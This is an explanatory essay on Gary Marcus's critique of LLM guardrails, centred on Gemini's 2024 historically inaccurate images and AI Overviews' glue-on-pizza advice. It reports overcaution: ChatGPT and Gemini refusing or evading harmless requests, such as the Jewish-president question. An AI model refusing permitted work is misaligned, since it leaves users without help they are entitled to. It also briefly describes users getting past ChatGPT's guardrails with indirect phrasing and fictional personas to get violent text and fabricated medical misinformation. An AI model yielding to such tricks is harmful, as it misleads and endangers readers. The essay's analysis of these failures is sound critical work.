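# Gary Marcus on Google's Gemini images and AI Overviews errors of 2024

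## Marcus's case against guardrails before the Google incidents

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In 2024 he wrote about two public failures of Google products. In February, Gemini generated historically false pictures of people, and in May, Google's AI-written search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza. He saw both as examples of a weakness he had been describing for years in guardrails, the rules, filters, instructions and extra training that companies add to an LLM to stop unwanted output. Marcus argues that guardrails fail unpredictably because the underlying model does not understand users' requests or the material it repeats.

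Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, according to his Project Syndicate author biography, *Gary Marcus*. He also founded two AI companies, Robust.AI and Geometric Intelligence; Uber acquired the latter in 2016, according to InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*. He argues mainly through his newsletter, *Marcus on AI* (formerly *The Road to AI We Can Trust*), which has more than 123,000 subscribers. Its theme, which has changed little, is that LLMs are unreliable and that making them bigger will not fix this. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he repeated this complaint and linked it to the industry's lack of profits. He made the political side of his case in a PBS News television interview that September, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

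Marcus's doubts go back to an experiment he ran in the 1990s and described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for a computing magazine. He trained small neural networks (LLMs are also neural networks) on the very simple task of returning the number they were given. The training numbers were all even and written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that such systems are good at interpolation (handling cases close to their training examples) and poor at extrapolation (applying a rule to cases unlike them). He applies this result in much of what he says about guardrails.

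### How a model produces text, and how a guardrail is added

An LLM writes one word or piece of a word at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece based on the text so far, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run huge amounts of text through the program and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better. Developers don't write facts or rules of good conduct into the program by hand.

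Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave an example in early 2023, in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*. When people asked ChatGPT what the gender of the first US president would be, it sometimes answered correctly, sometimes answered wrongly and sometimes declined to answer.

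Developers can steer an LLM's output in several ways. The deepest is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model itself. People compare or grade sample answers, and developers typically train a second model to predict those grades, then adjust the LLM until its answers score well. In a newsletter piece that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus described this method as the module that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT "to put some guardrails in place".

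A company can give a model hidden instructions without changing the model itself, either by placing its own text ahead of the user's or by rewriting the user's request. The user normally sees neither. Filters are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. The crudest method is to pick out particular words or questions and return a stock reply, or nothing.

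OpenAI patched ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, after users got racist and sexist answers from it, including one about who makes a good scientist. The patched version responded to such prompts with what Marcus and Davis called a largely canned refusal. The patch worked to some extent, but they judged the guardrails "in some ways too strict and others too loose" because users got around them by phrasing requests indirectly, while ChatGPT was absurdly cautious about harmless questions.

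### The argument of February 2023

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Marcus said in a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, that toxic output from LLMs was "never going to be solved" and that almost all the effort was going into "Band-Aids". He argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, did not store information in labelled fields as a database does. A programmer can ask a database for every record with a certain ZIP code, or exclude every record of a certain kind. With GPT-3, a programmer could not add a rule against saying anything mean-spirited, or search the possible answers and remove the dangerous ones. Marcus's example was a trial of GPT-3 in suicide prevention, in which the system endorsed a user's stated wish to die.

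Put that way, the point is too strong. A company can run a second program to check an answer before anyone reads it, though Marcus could fairly reply that the second program is usually a pattern-matcher too. He has since settled on a more careful claim about reliability, telling Hoffmann that nobody can give an LLM an instruction and "expect them to reliably follow it".

Marcus made his case most fully in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, published in February 2023. He began by granting that ChatGPT behaved better than earlier systems. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after a day in 2016, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific text, after two days in November 2022. ChatGPT, by contrast, rarely said anything overtly racist and often refused simple requests for lies. Marcus attributed the difference to guardrails, which he called "lipstick on an amoral pig".

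1. ChatGPT's answers depend on how the words of a request match the words in two bodies of training material: the text behind the language model and the human judgements behind its tuning. All that counts is "superficial similarity, defined over sequences of words".
2. So the system has no moral view. It can look left-wing on one request and right-wing on the next, depending on what the words happen to match.
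3. The guardrails come out of the same process. They respond to the wording of a request, and no concept of violence or deceit stands behind them.
4. Wording and harm often come apart. A harmless question can resemble forbidden ones, and a harmful request can come in unfamiliar words.
5. Guardrails will therefore block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. A patch will cover the failure that somebody found and leave its neighbours open.

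Marcus implies the fourth step more than he argues for it, and his essay deals mostly with harmful requests that got through. His argument depends mostly on the third step. A spam filter can be dependable without a moral view of fraud, so the absence of a moral agent inside ChatGPT would not by itself make its guardrails weak. They are weak if they track surface wording, which Marcus inferred from the failures without offering any measurement of what goes on inside the model.

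Marcus had many examples of ChatGPT's guardrails failing. Shira Eisenberg, who was probing ChatGPT for weaknesses, sent him vile and violent replies it had given her and wondered why the usual refusal had not appeared. Shawn Oakley, a software engineer, had spent a month getting it to write conspiracy theories about politicians and medical misinformation that cited nonexistent studies, in some cases by using a fictional persona. Another user's profane attempt had drawn nearly four million views on Twitter that week. Marcus expected OpenAI to patch the anomaly Eisenberg had found and people to discover others soon afterwards, "because the patches are invariably superficial".

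These examples show that determined people could break ChatGPT's guardrails two months after its release, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see the same output. They came from people who were trying to break the guardrails, and Marcus himself described Oakley's prompts as quite involved. Marcus and Davis acknowledged a similar limit when they set up a public database of LLM errors in early 2023. Contributors had to name the model, describe the error and supply a screenshot or the text, but the database took no examples of correct answers, and its founders wrote that no single example can suffice.

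The same article has better support for the third step. Marcus and Davis cite work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that LLMs solve arithmetic problems more accurately with numbers that are common in the training text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. A system that understood addition would be equally accurate with both. The finding concerns arithmetic, however, and Marcus extends it to the detection of harmful requests by analogy.

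### The tweet about a Jewish president

Marcus's best-known example of the opposite failure, too much caution, is a tweet he posted on Christmas Day 2022, which went viral. In his February 2024 piece *Has Google gone too woke?*, he recalled it as a joke about ChatGPT's "shoddy guardrails and feeble comprehension" and linked it to a question he had asked the chatbot about Jewish presidents. He added that the comedian John Oliver had found it funny enough to put on television.

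Oliver's programme aired on 26 February 2023. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ChatGPT was asked "what religion will the first Jewish president of the United States be". It replied that "it is not possible to predict the religion" of such a person and recommended considering the individual's qualifications and experience instead.

The question contains its own answer, so caution cannot justify the reply. Marcus's account fits the exchange well, because the words "religion" and "president" occur together in many questions that a company would like its chatbot to avoid, and the reply suits those questions. But one exchange is not enough to rule out another explanation, that raters may have rewarded evasive answers about religion so heavily that the model evaded a question it could otherwise have answered. In that case, the fault lies in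 how OpenAI tuned the model, and more careful tuning could remove it.

Oliver reached a conclusion similar to Marcus's. He said the danger was less that chatbots would become unbearably "woke" than that their makers cannot always control how they respond to new guidance. He also cited research which found that attempts to filter toxic speech out of such systems could reduce their coverage of texts about marginalised groups and of the dialects those groups speak. A filter that catches insults aimed at a minority can easily catch the minority's own writing too, since the two share vocabulary.

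### What *Rebooting AI* proposed instead

Marcus's alternative predates ChatGPT. He and Davis set it out in 2019 in *Rebooting AI*, a book about the machine learning of its day, and in February 2024 he called the end of the book prescient. In a passage near the end, which they quoted again in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, they wrote that the way out of "this mess" was to build machines with common sense, cognitive models and powerful tools for reasoning. Together these could produce the deep understanding that machines need to "reliably anticipate and evaluate the consequences of their own actions".

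Trujillo (2023), in *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, collects the book's definitions of common sense and deep understanding. Common sense is widely shared knowledge of how the world works and what can plausibly happen in it, including a grasp of objects, time, space and cause. Deep understanding is the ability to reason about how things affect one another as circumstances change. Marcus and Davis also call for a "well-structured set of core ethical values", and hold that any system capable of significant harm should understand the consequences of its actions and weigh human well-being when choosing what to do.

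This explains why Marcus regards guardrails as the wrong kind of remedy. Marcus and Davis argue in the book that safe behaviour should follow from knowing what an action would do. They gave InfoQ the example of a robot waiter, which should know without being told that it must not hand a guest a broken glass. Guardrails would need to list broken glasses, chipped glasses and every other hazard. They did not think understanding was enough, though, and in the same interview they also called for ordinary safety engineering, an understanding of human values, and government regulation.

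The weak point in Marcus's case was that nobody had built the alternative he proposed. The recipe was to start with built-in knowledge of time, space, causality and people, represent concepts explicitly, add methods of reasoning over them, and let the system learn the rest from experience. Trujillo thought it read more like a "wish list" than a plan, and objected that the book never seriously asks whether general machine intelligence is possible. Marcus and Davis have acknowledged how hard the work is. They published a detailed symbolic model of how to reason about containers when information is incomplete, which is a small part of common sense, and later described their solution as "hardly elegant". Even if Marcus was right about the defects of guardrails, he had no working replacement to offer a company deciding what to do with its existing model.

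### Two claims to test

Marcus's writing up to early 2024 contains two claims about guardrails that are easy to run together.

One of Marcus's arguments is that guardrails both refuse requests they should allow and allow requests they should refuse, often in the same product in the same week. By February 2023 he had examples of each kind of error from ChatGPT. That much is hard to dispute, since almost any filter makes both kinds of error, and tightening it usually reduces one while increasing the other. But Marcus also holds that the errors are hard to foresee, because they depend on accidents of wording, and that patching one leaves similar cases unfixed. Evidence for this would be a guardrail that misfires on requests its designers never considered, or a fixed failure that returns when the request is phrased slightly differently.

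Marcus also claimed that bigger models trained on more data would not fix this. The ChatGPT examples could not confirm that forecast, because they all came from one generation of system. He had argued in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall", that scaling would not lead to general intelligence, and in *Has Google gone too woke?* he applied the argument to guardrails. Some things had scaled exponentially, he wrote, but not the ability to give machines the commonsense understanding of history, culture and human values that sensible guardrails need.

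The blogger Scott Alexander had already raised the obvious objection to this style of forecast, which is that Marcus makes fun of language models' mistakes and the models keep getting better. Marcus conceded in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that this was "true as far it goes". He and Davis have since answered that any one example can be fixed, "but examples keep rolling in". This reply is convincing only if the new examples are about as easy to find as the old ones were. If they take more effort to find each year and come from more unusual cases, Alexander's description fits the record better than Marcus's.

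Marcus could also be right about why guardrails failed both ways in 2023 and still be wrong in his forecast, because larger models might learn distinctions fine enough to make such failures rare. The forecast is hard to test fairly because companies seldom change only the size of a model. They also change the human-feedback training, the hidden instructions and the filters. A newer chatbot that no longer failed on the Jewish president example would count against his pessimism about guardrails in general, but it would not show that scale was responsible for the improvement.

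## Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

### From launch to pause

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation, including pictures of people, to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. By 21 February, users of X (formerly Twitter) were sharing historically inaccurate results, including black Founding Fathers of the United States, female popes, racially mixed soldiers of Nazi Germany and women in the Apollo 11 crew. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people.

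Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. "Historical contexts have more nuance to them," he added (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Marcus published "Has Google gone too woke?" the same day. Google paused all pictures of people on the morning of 22 February, and Prabhakar Raghavan, one of its senior vice presidents, published an explanation the next day.

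Raghavan (2024) named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Marcus had described both kinds of error in ChatGPT a year earlier. The first could have occurred simply because Google's staff never told the system to treat historical requests differently. The second, the system's growing caution, supports his case better, because the developers had not intended it and Raghavan did not explain how it came about.

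### "Lousy software"

Marcus wrote while the errors were still easy to reproduce. When he asked for popes, Gemini produced dozens of fictional ones and hardly any real ones, with no indication that the fictional ones were imaginary. He also pointed to Gemini's refusals and guessed that Google would soon patch some of them.

Marcus distanced himself from the entrepreneur Mike Solana, who had covered the same pictures in *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*. "I think it is just lousy software," Marcus wrote. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Sasha Luccioni had documented that image generators underrepresent minorities, and he thought it was good that Google was trying to correct this, however ineptly.

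Marcus gave two reasons why the correction is hard, one of which is the training data. Image models learn from a mixture of recent photographs, archive pictures and stills from old films, and much of that material comes from times when women and minorities were shut out of many professions. A model trained on this mixture has no good way to infer what a representative group of doctors would look like today.

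The other reason is what he called intelligence. A sensible system would infer what kind of picture the user wants. It would distinguish the crew of Apollo 11 from present-day astronauts, and a request for real photographs from a request for invented characters in an advertisement. If it couldn't tell, it would ask. Marcus's test was that "CEOs from the 1950s" should produce different pictures from "CEOs from the present". The first set should reflect the discrimination of the period, and the second should not be all white men.

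Marcus quoted Solana and agreed with him about transparency. Outsiders don't know what data the companies train their models on or what hidden text they add to users' requests.

Marcus predicted in his subtitle that improvement was unlikely "anytime soon", and wrote in the text that getting the balance right was "way outside current AI's wheelhouse". His forecast is hard to score because he set no date, but the CEO test is specific enough for anyone to run.

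Marcus's argument is weakest where it moves from Gemini's failure to the limits of AI in general. Gemini drew popes inaccurately, but this may have happened because a step meant to distinguish historical requests from ordinary ones failed, or because Google built the system without such a step. Only the first would be direct evidence for Marcus's view, and we can't tell which happened without knowing how Google tuned Gemini.

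### How diversity tuning works

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and if a user asks only for "a veterinarian," it tends to draw the kind of person most often captioned with that word. A developer can change this by choosing different training pictures, adjusting the generator itself, or changing the prompt before it reaches the generator. The last method takes the least work, and OpenAI had used methods of this kind for well over a year before Gemini's launch.

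In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make its image generator DALL-E 2 show more diverse people when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied, but it does not describe how the technique worked. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that, for the next version, ChatGPT expands the user's short request into a longer prompt for the generator. Early testers had mostly received pictures of people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to specify more varied people in these longer prompts.

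When ChatGPT rewrote a prompt, it was supposed to add such details only where the user had left them open. OpenAI admitted that rewriting could change the meaning of a request, and that early versions had sometimes added people to scenes that had none. It also scored how well different set-ups matched the behaviour it wanted, though the scores were useful only for comparison. The untuned system scored 60.8, and tuned instructions raised this to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the higher-scoring ones were too slow and inconvenient.

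Even the conditional version depended heavily on wording. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E 3 that March and April and read the prompts as ChatGPT had rewritten them. When they asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT typically wrote "a diverse group", and slightly under half of 20 pictures showed some range of skin tones. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity and the pictures generally showed little of it. The test was small, but it is good evidence for Marcus's older claim that guardrails respond to surface wording, since nobody would deliberately make diversity depend on the words "a group of".

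Raghavan did not name the method that Google used in Gemini. Solana's follow-up report, *Google's Culture of Fear*, gives the fullest account, based on interviews with unnamed employees. They described a small language model used only to rewrite picture requests. It might turn "show me an auto mechanic" into a list of mechanics of different ethnicities and genders, and pass that to the image model. Solana's outline of the system includes checks for self-harm, children and real people, but no check for a historical setting. If that outline is accurate and complete, Gemini's inaccurate pictures of popes came mainly from the lack of such a check, rather than from the language model attempting one and getting it wrong.

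### Why a blanket rule can look reasonable

An invented example shows how a competent team might still choose a rule that ignores context. Suppose users send 100 requests for pictures of people. In 95 of them, users want a range of people, and in the other 5, the historical setting determines who should appear. Assume the generator shows a range whenever the prompt tells it to, and never otherwise.

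| Rule | Historical requests wrongly diversified (of 5) | Open requests left without a range (of 95) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Instruction added to every request | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Instruction added after a context check that is right 80% of the time | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| The same, with a check that is right 98% of the time | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 |

The blanket rule is right more often than any context check with an accuracy below 95%, so a team that tracked only average accuracy would keep the rule.

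The errors are not equally harmful, though. A dull set of dog-walkers goes unnoticed, but a picture of a black soldier in a Nazi uniform spread around the world. If one false historical picture does as much damage as *w* dull ones, the blanket rule does as much damage as 5*w* dull pictures, and the 80% check as much as *w* + 19. The check is then better when *w* is above 4.75, and after February 2024 Google could hardly have put *w* that low.

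A designer can also make the check more cautious by leaving out the diversity instruction whenever a request contains a date before 1960 or a word such as "pope". That would have prevented most of the famous pictures without requiring any understanding of history. It would not have prevented one of the examples in Solana's first essay, in which Gemini drew Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as Asian men. Page and Brin are living people, and a request for a picture of the men who started Google need not contain a date or an old-fashioned title. Marcus expects every patch to miss similar cases like this one.

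### Whose fault was it?

Marcus returned to Gemini in *Taming Silicon Valley*, his 2024 book on AI policy. He wrote that Gemini had drawn its absurd pictures because "nobody actually knows how to make reliable guardrails". Elsewhere in the book, he repeated his older complaint that patches leave similar errors behind.

The lawyer and writer Michael Rosen quoted the Gemini passage in a review, the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, but argued that Google knew perfectly well how to make guardrails and made unsound ones because its programmers held progressive assumptions about race and gender. He cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told staff in a memo that some responses had "shown bias" and that "we got it wrong" (Fortune, 2024). Rosen wrote that Google then adjusted its settings and fixed the problem.

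Pichai's words do not establish the cause, because he would have had to write much the same whatever it was. The repair also took more than a quick change of settings, since Google kept the feature off for six months. Rosen's argument also does not fit well with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI shared Google's aim but tried to limit the rewriting to requests that left people unspecified, so the aim alone is not enough to produce an image of a black George Washington.

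Solana had better evidence for the same view. He reported that Gemini mixed the races in historically white settings but not in historically black, Asian or Native American ones. Software that was merely bad at history should make mistakes in both kinds of setting. But he relied on screenshots and his own queries, not a systematic sample, and the pattern could also have a more innocent cause. Google was trying to correct a generator that drew too many white people, and that correction would change white settings most. Former Google employees interviewed in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) blamed a company culture that put diversity above excellence. Their recollections might explain why colleagues did not object to the tuning, but they are little help in understanding how it worked.

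Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, blamed poor planning. In a 2024 essay for Time, she argued that Google had taken a "one size fits all" approach when it should have listed who would ask for what and designed for each case. The developers had foreseen the embarrassment of a generator that drew mostly white people, but they had missed historical requests. She considered both foreseeable, though she thought a scandal over pro-white bias was easier to predict. She guessed that the people at Google who were best at this kind of foresight had too little power. *Oversight of AI* (2024), her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September, lists foresight among the gaps in the industry's approach.

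Solana's sources support her more than him on this point. They told Solana that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, somebody at Google foresaw the problem and the company released the feature anyway. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave a similar diagnosis in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. He told Casey Newton that the problem was "solvable" but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it in time.

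Mitchell and Willner thought a company could build a system that recognised historical requests if it put in the effort, but Marcus thought the available models were not capable of it. One could test this by keeping the generator and the diversity instruction as they are, adding a step that considers context, and trying the system on requests its designers have not seen. The fault lay in Google's planning if the errors mostly disappear, but Marcus is right if they come back whenever the wording changes. The accusation about values needs other evidence, such as Google's hidden instructions (which it has not published) and launch reviews, or a matched set of historical prompts about white and non-white societies.

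### Testing diversity against history

Within months, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles ran an experiment close to this one, reported in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. They used a language model and Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had been present, and two people checked a sample of the labels and found about 93% correct. They then asked DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion for pictures of each group, with and without an added request for diversity, and used software to classify the faces. They could not test Gemini because Google had paused it.

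The diversity instructions cut accuracy by 11% on average. The figures below are the percentages of racial or gender groups that DALL-E 3's pictures correctly included or left out when it was given one of the two instructions.

| What DALL-E 3 received | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.9 | 78.4 |
| Request plus diversity instruction | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| The same, after a language model reasoned step by step | 62.9 | 71.8 |
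| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5 | 79.3 |

Wan and colleagues' most revealing result was the step-by-step one. The language model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and then, because of the diversity instruction, plan ways to change that. It had the historical fact but did not put it first. Marcus would call this a failure of understanding, and it is one, but a clearer instruction about what should take priority largely fixed it. With retrieved facts, the system did better than it had with no diversity instruction. It was still wrong about three racial groups in ten, although some of those errors may have come from the face-classifying software.

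A later study, *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), came closer to Marcus's own test. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues wrote 60 short prompts and generated 100 images for each with nine models. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", left race and gender open. The other 40, such as "pope" and "medieval European farmer", fixed one of the two. The contrast between the two farmer prompts closely resembles the one between Marcus's two sets of CEOs.

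Most of the models rarely added diversity where it did not belong. More often they showed too little of it elsewhere, as did Google's Imagen 3, the successor to the model behind the February pictures. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the widest range of people but also the most misplaced diversity. Friedrich and colleagues also tested different corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding race and gender terms at random produced the same error as Gemini. Using Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to identify which details each prompt left open and rewrite it accordingly reduced both missing and misplaced diversity, and worked better than every other method they compared.

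Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, two months after Marcus's post, so an ordinary language model of that spring could make most of the distinctions he had placed far beyond current AI, at least for short, plainly worded prompts. Sixty prompts are too few to show how well the method handles odd phrasing, which is where Marcus expects trouble. Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark assigns a single race to the Roman legionary, though Rome recruited soldiers on three continents. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) goes further and argues, from interviews with users, that a simple contest between diversity and fact is too narrow a way to think about such pictures. One participant thought "that's just how it is" on seeing a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus.

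Evidence unrelated to diversity tuning supports Marcus's broader complaint that image models have a poor grasp of history. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three open models, using neutral prompts such as a person listening to music in the 18th century. The pictures included headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th and a laptop in the 1930s. For some periods, the models also drew mixtures of race and gender that were implausible according to a language model's estimates. Removing Google's diversity instruction would have prevented the most notorious pictures but would not have fixed this weakness.

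### After the pause

Google began to restore pictures of people in late August 2024, with Imagen 3, for paying users who wrote in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical changes, better test sets and exercises in which staff tried to provoke bad results. This is roughly the work that Mitchell and Willner had said was missing. Gemini still would not draw children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals. Free users started to get the feature in February 2025, as Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

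By December 2025 Google had opened its newer image model, nicknamed Nano Banana, to Workspace users of all ages, including schoolchildren. *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025), Google's announcement, included a sample request for a public square in ancient Rome. Gemini's pictures of ancient Romans were among those Solana had mocked in February 2024. A sample prompt doesn't show how well the model handles such requests, but this one suggests that Google was no longer worried about them.

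The old bias has since returned, if it ever went away. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, found that both "overwhelmingly default to white, light-skinned subjects" when the prompt doesn't mention race. This casts doubt on Rosen's claim, in the same review, that the bias problem in OpenAI's generator "vanishes" once the company cleans up its data. It also supports part of Marcus's forecast. Google seems to have stopped the inaccurate images of popes largely by correcting less, whereas Marcus had asked for a system that shows a range of people only where that is appropriate.

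Marcus's pessimism about AI's ability to judge historical context has held up less well. *AnachroBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice objects that do not belong in old photographs, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help decide which objects would be out of place in pictures taken between 1870 and 1929. The researchers checked Gemini's choices themselves and threw out the doubtful ones. The task concerns objects rather than people, but it also requires a model to tell one period from another.

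## AI Overviews and glue on pizza, May 2024

### What searchers saw

On 14 May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to all US users. Within days people were posting absurd answers it had given. The most famous came from a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Google suggested mixing cheese into the sauce and adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier, as the blogger John Gruber (2024) recorded. Users soon found the likely source, an 11-year-old joke on Reddit by the user "fucksmith".

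Asked how many rocks a person should eat, Google replied that geologists at UC Berkeley recommended at least one small rock a day. The claim came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. ResFrac, which makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing, had reposted part of the article in 2021 because the photograph showed one of its advisers. Defector's *Google's Got Nothing But Wrong Answers* pointed out that Google cited ResFrac, not The Onion. ResFrac later added a greeting to "our AI visitors" above its explanation in *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021).

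Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, though he got the rock advice himself. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* reported that one apparent fake led to a correction in The New York Times. Proof News examined about two dozen answers and checked the ones that users had sent in. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published the company's explanation in the post *AI Overviews* on 30 May. She denied that Google had ever produced the supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but she did not deny the ones about glue and rocks.

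### "Partial regurgitation"

Marcus responded on about 22 May, as the glue answer was spreading, with *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work*. It opened with a remark about hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that LLMs produce, by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently retired from Google. Hinton said that people hallucinate too and gave Marcus as an example, claiming that he did not understand neural networks and was making up an account of how they work. Hinton argued that LLMs do not paste together text from the web because "they're not storing any text. They're storing these weights", the internal numbers that training adjusts.

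Marcus had already answered Hinton in early 2024, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. He agreed that a network does not literally store its training text and said that "pastiche" was only an analogy. But he argued that it breaks the text into small, scattered pieces and can sometimes rebuild the original from them. His best evidence was The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which included a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from short prompts.

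Marcus used the pizza answer as an example of close but inexact copying. The Reddit user had told the cook to mix in an eighth of a cup of glue, and Google told the cook to add it. Google also changed "Elmer's glue" to "non-toxic glue" and "a little extra tackiness" to "more tackiness". Marcus called this partial regurgitation and compared it to a high-school student plagiarising by changing a few words.

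Marcus explained the changes by saying that LLMs cluster similar things together "in a giant n-dimensional space". A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in that space. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "mix" and "add" in recipes, end up near one another, so a model can easily produce one where its source had the other. Marcus concluded that LLMs become paraphrasing machines almost automatically, with no knowledge of food, adhesives or the human body. He wrote that a real general intelligence would consider what the recipe would do to someone who ate it, and that partial regurgitation, however fluent, "does not, and will not ever, constitute genuine comprehension".

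### From query to answer

Marcus's post treats the glue answer as the work of an LLM alone, but AI Overviews combines an LLM with a search engine. Google described the design only in outline. Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, filled in the likely details for MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*:

1. Google's software decides whether a query should get a summary at all.
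2. The search engine looks through its index for pages that match the query and ranks them.
3. A version of Gemini customised for search receives the query together with text from some of these pages, and writes a summary.
4. Google places the summary above the ordinary results and adds links to pages.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves pages for a query and gives them to a model to use in its answer. Companies use this technique largely to reduce hallucination. Google would not confirm to MIT Technology Review that AI Overviews works this way, but Reid's description fits it closely. She wrote that Google built the summaries to show only information that top web results support.

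For that reason, Reid said, AI Overviews generally does not make things up the way other LLM products might. She attributed most errors to misread queries or nuances of language on web pages, and to a shortage of good pages. She described the rock question as a data void, a query on which the web has little serious content. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and the reposted satire was almost the only material on the subject. She blamed the glue advice on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums.

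The data void is a good explanation for the advice to eat rocks, but not for the advice to put glue on pizza. Cheese sliding off pizza is a common kitchen problem, and Newton noted that the older version of Google had handled such queries fine. Reid's general point that the errors arose on uncommon queries therefore understates her product's faults.

### What the glue shows about storage

Whether the glue answer counts against Hinton depends on how the joke reached the model. Some observers at the time suspected that the model had learned it in training, which Proof News thought plausible because Reddit is a prominent source of training text. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* linked the answer to Google's annual payment for Reddit's content and argued that people's random posts were poisoning Google's AI.

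The glue advice more likely came through retrieval. In June, Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got another AI summary recommending glue. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024), this summary cited news reports about the first mistake. Those reports were less than a month old, so the system had almost certainly fetched them from the web. When Android Authority tried the same search, it got no AI summary, but it did get a featured snippet suggesting "an eighth of a cup". A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from a page and displays above the results, without using an LLM to write it.

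A search engine can repeat nonsense without relying on an LLM's memory, and featured snippets also repeated jokes in May. AI Overviews had reported that Andrew Johnson, a president who died in 1875, earned 14 degrees from the University of Wisconsin, the last in 2012. The source was an alumni article, clearly labelled as humour, about graduates who share presidents' names. After the AI summary disappeared, Proof News still got a featured snippet with the same claim. Six months earlier, Full Fact (2023) had found snippets that listed health benefits of eating glass.

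None of this proves that the original glue answer came from retrieval, and the Reddit comment may also have been in Gemini's training data. But if the system did include the comment with the query, the close paraphrase is very little evidence of what Gemini's weights contain, because a model can reword text it is given without having memorised it. The example is weak evidence against Hinton, and much weaker than the examples in the newspaper's lawsuit, in which ChatGPT continued long passages when given their openings. A better test would be to turn off Gemini's access to search, give it the first few words of the Reddit comment, and see whether it could complete the rest.

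The same point weakens an argument from Hinton's side. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, had argued in February that ChatGPT does not merely echo its input, because its hallucinations are original and people can't trace them to particular sources. The glue answer does have a particular source, but probably only because a search engine supplied it, so it gives Marcus less support than it might seem to.

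### What it shows about understanding

Marcus also concluded that the system did not understand what it was repeating. That conclusion does not depend on where the joke came from. AI Overviews offered the Reddit comment's suggestion as a cooking tip, though an adult who read the comment would know that glue is not an ingredient.

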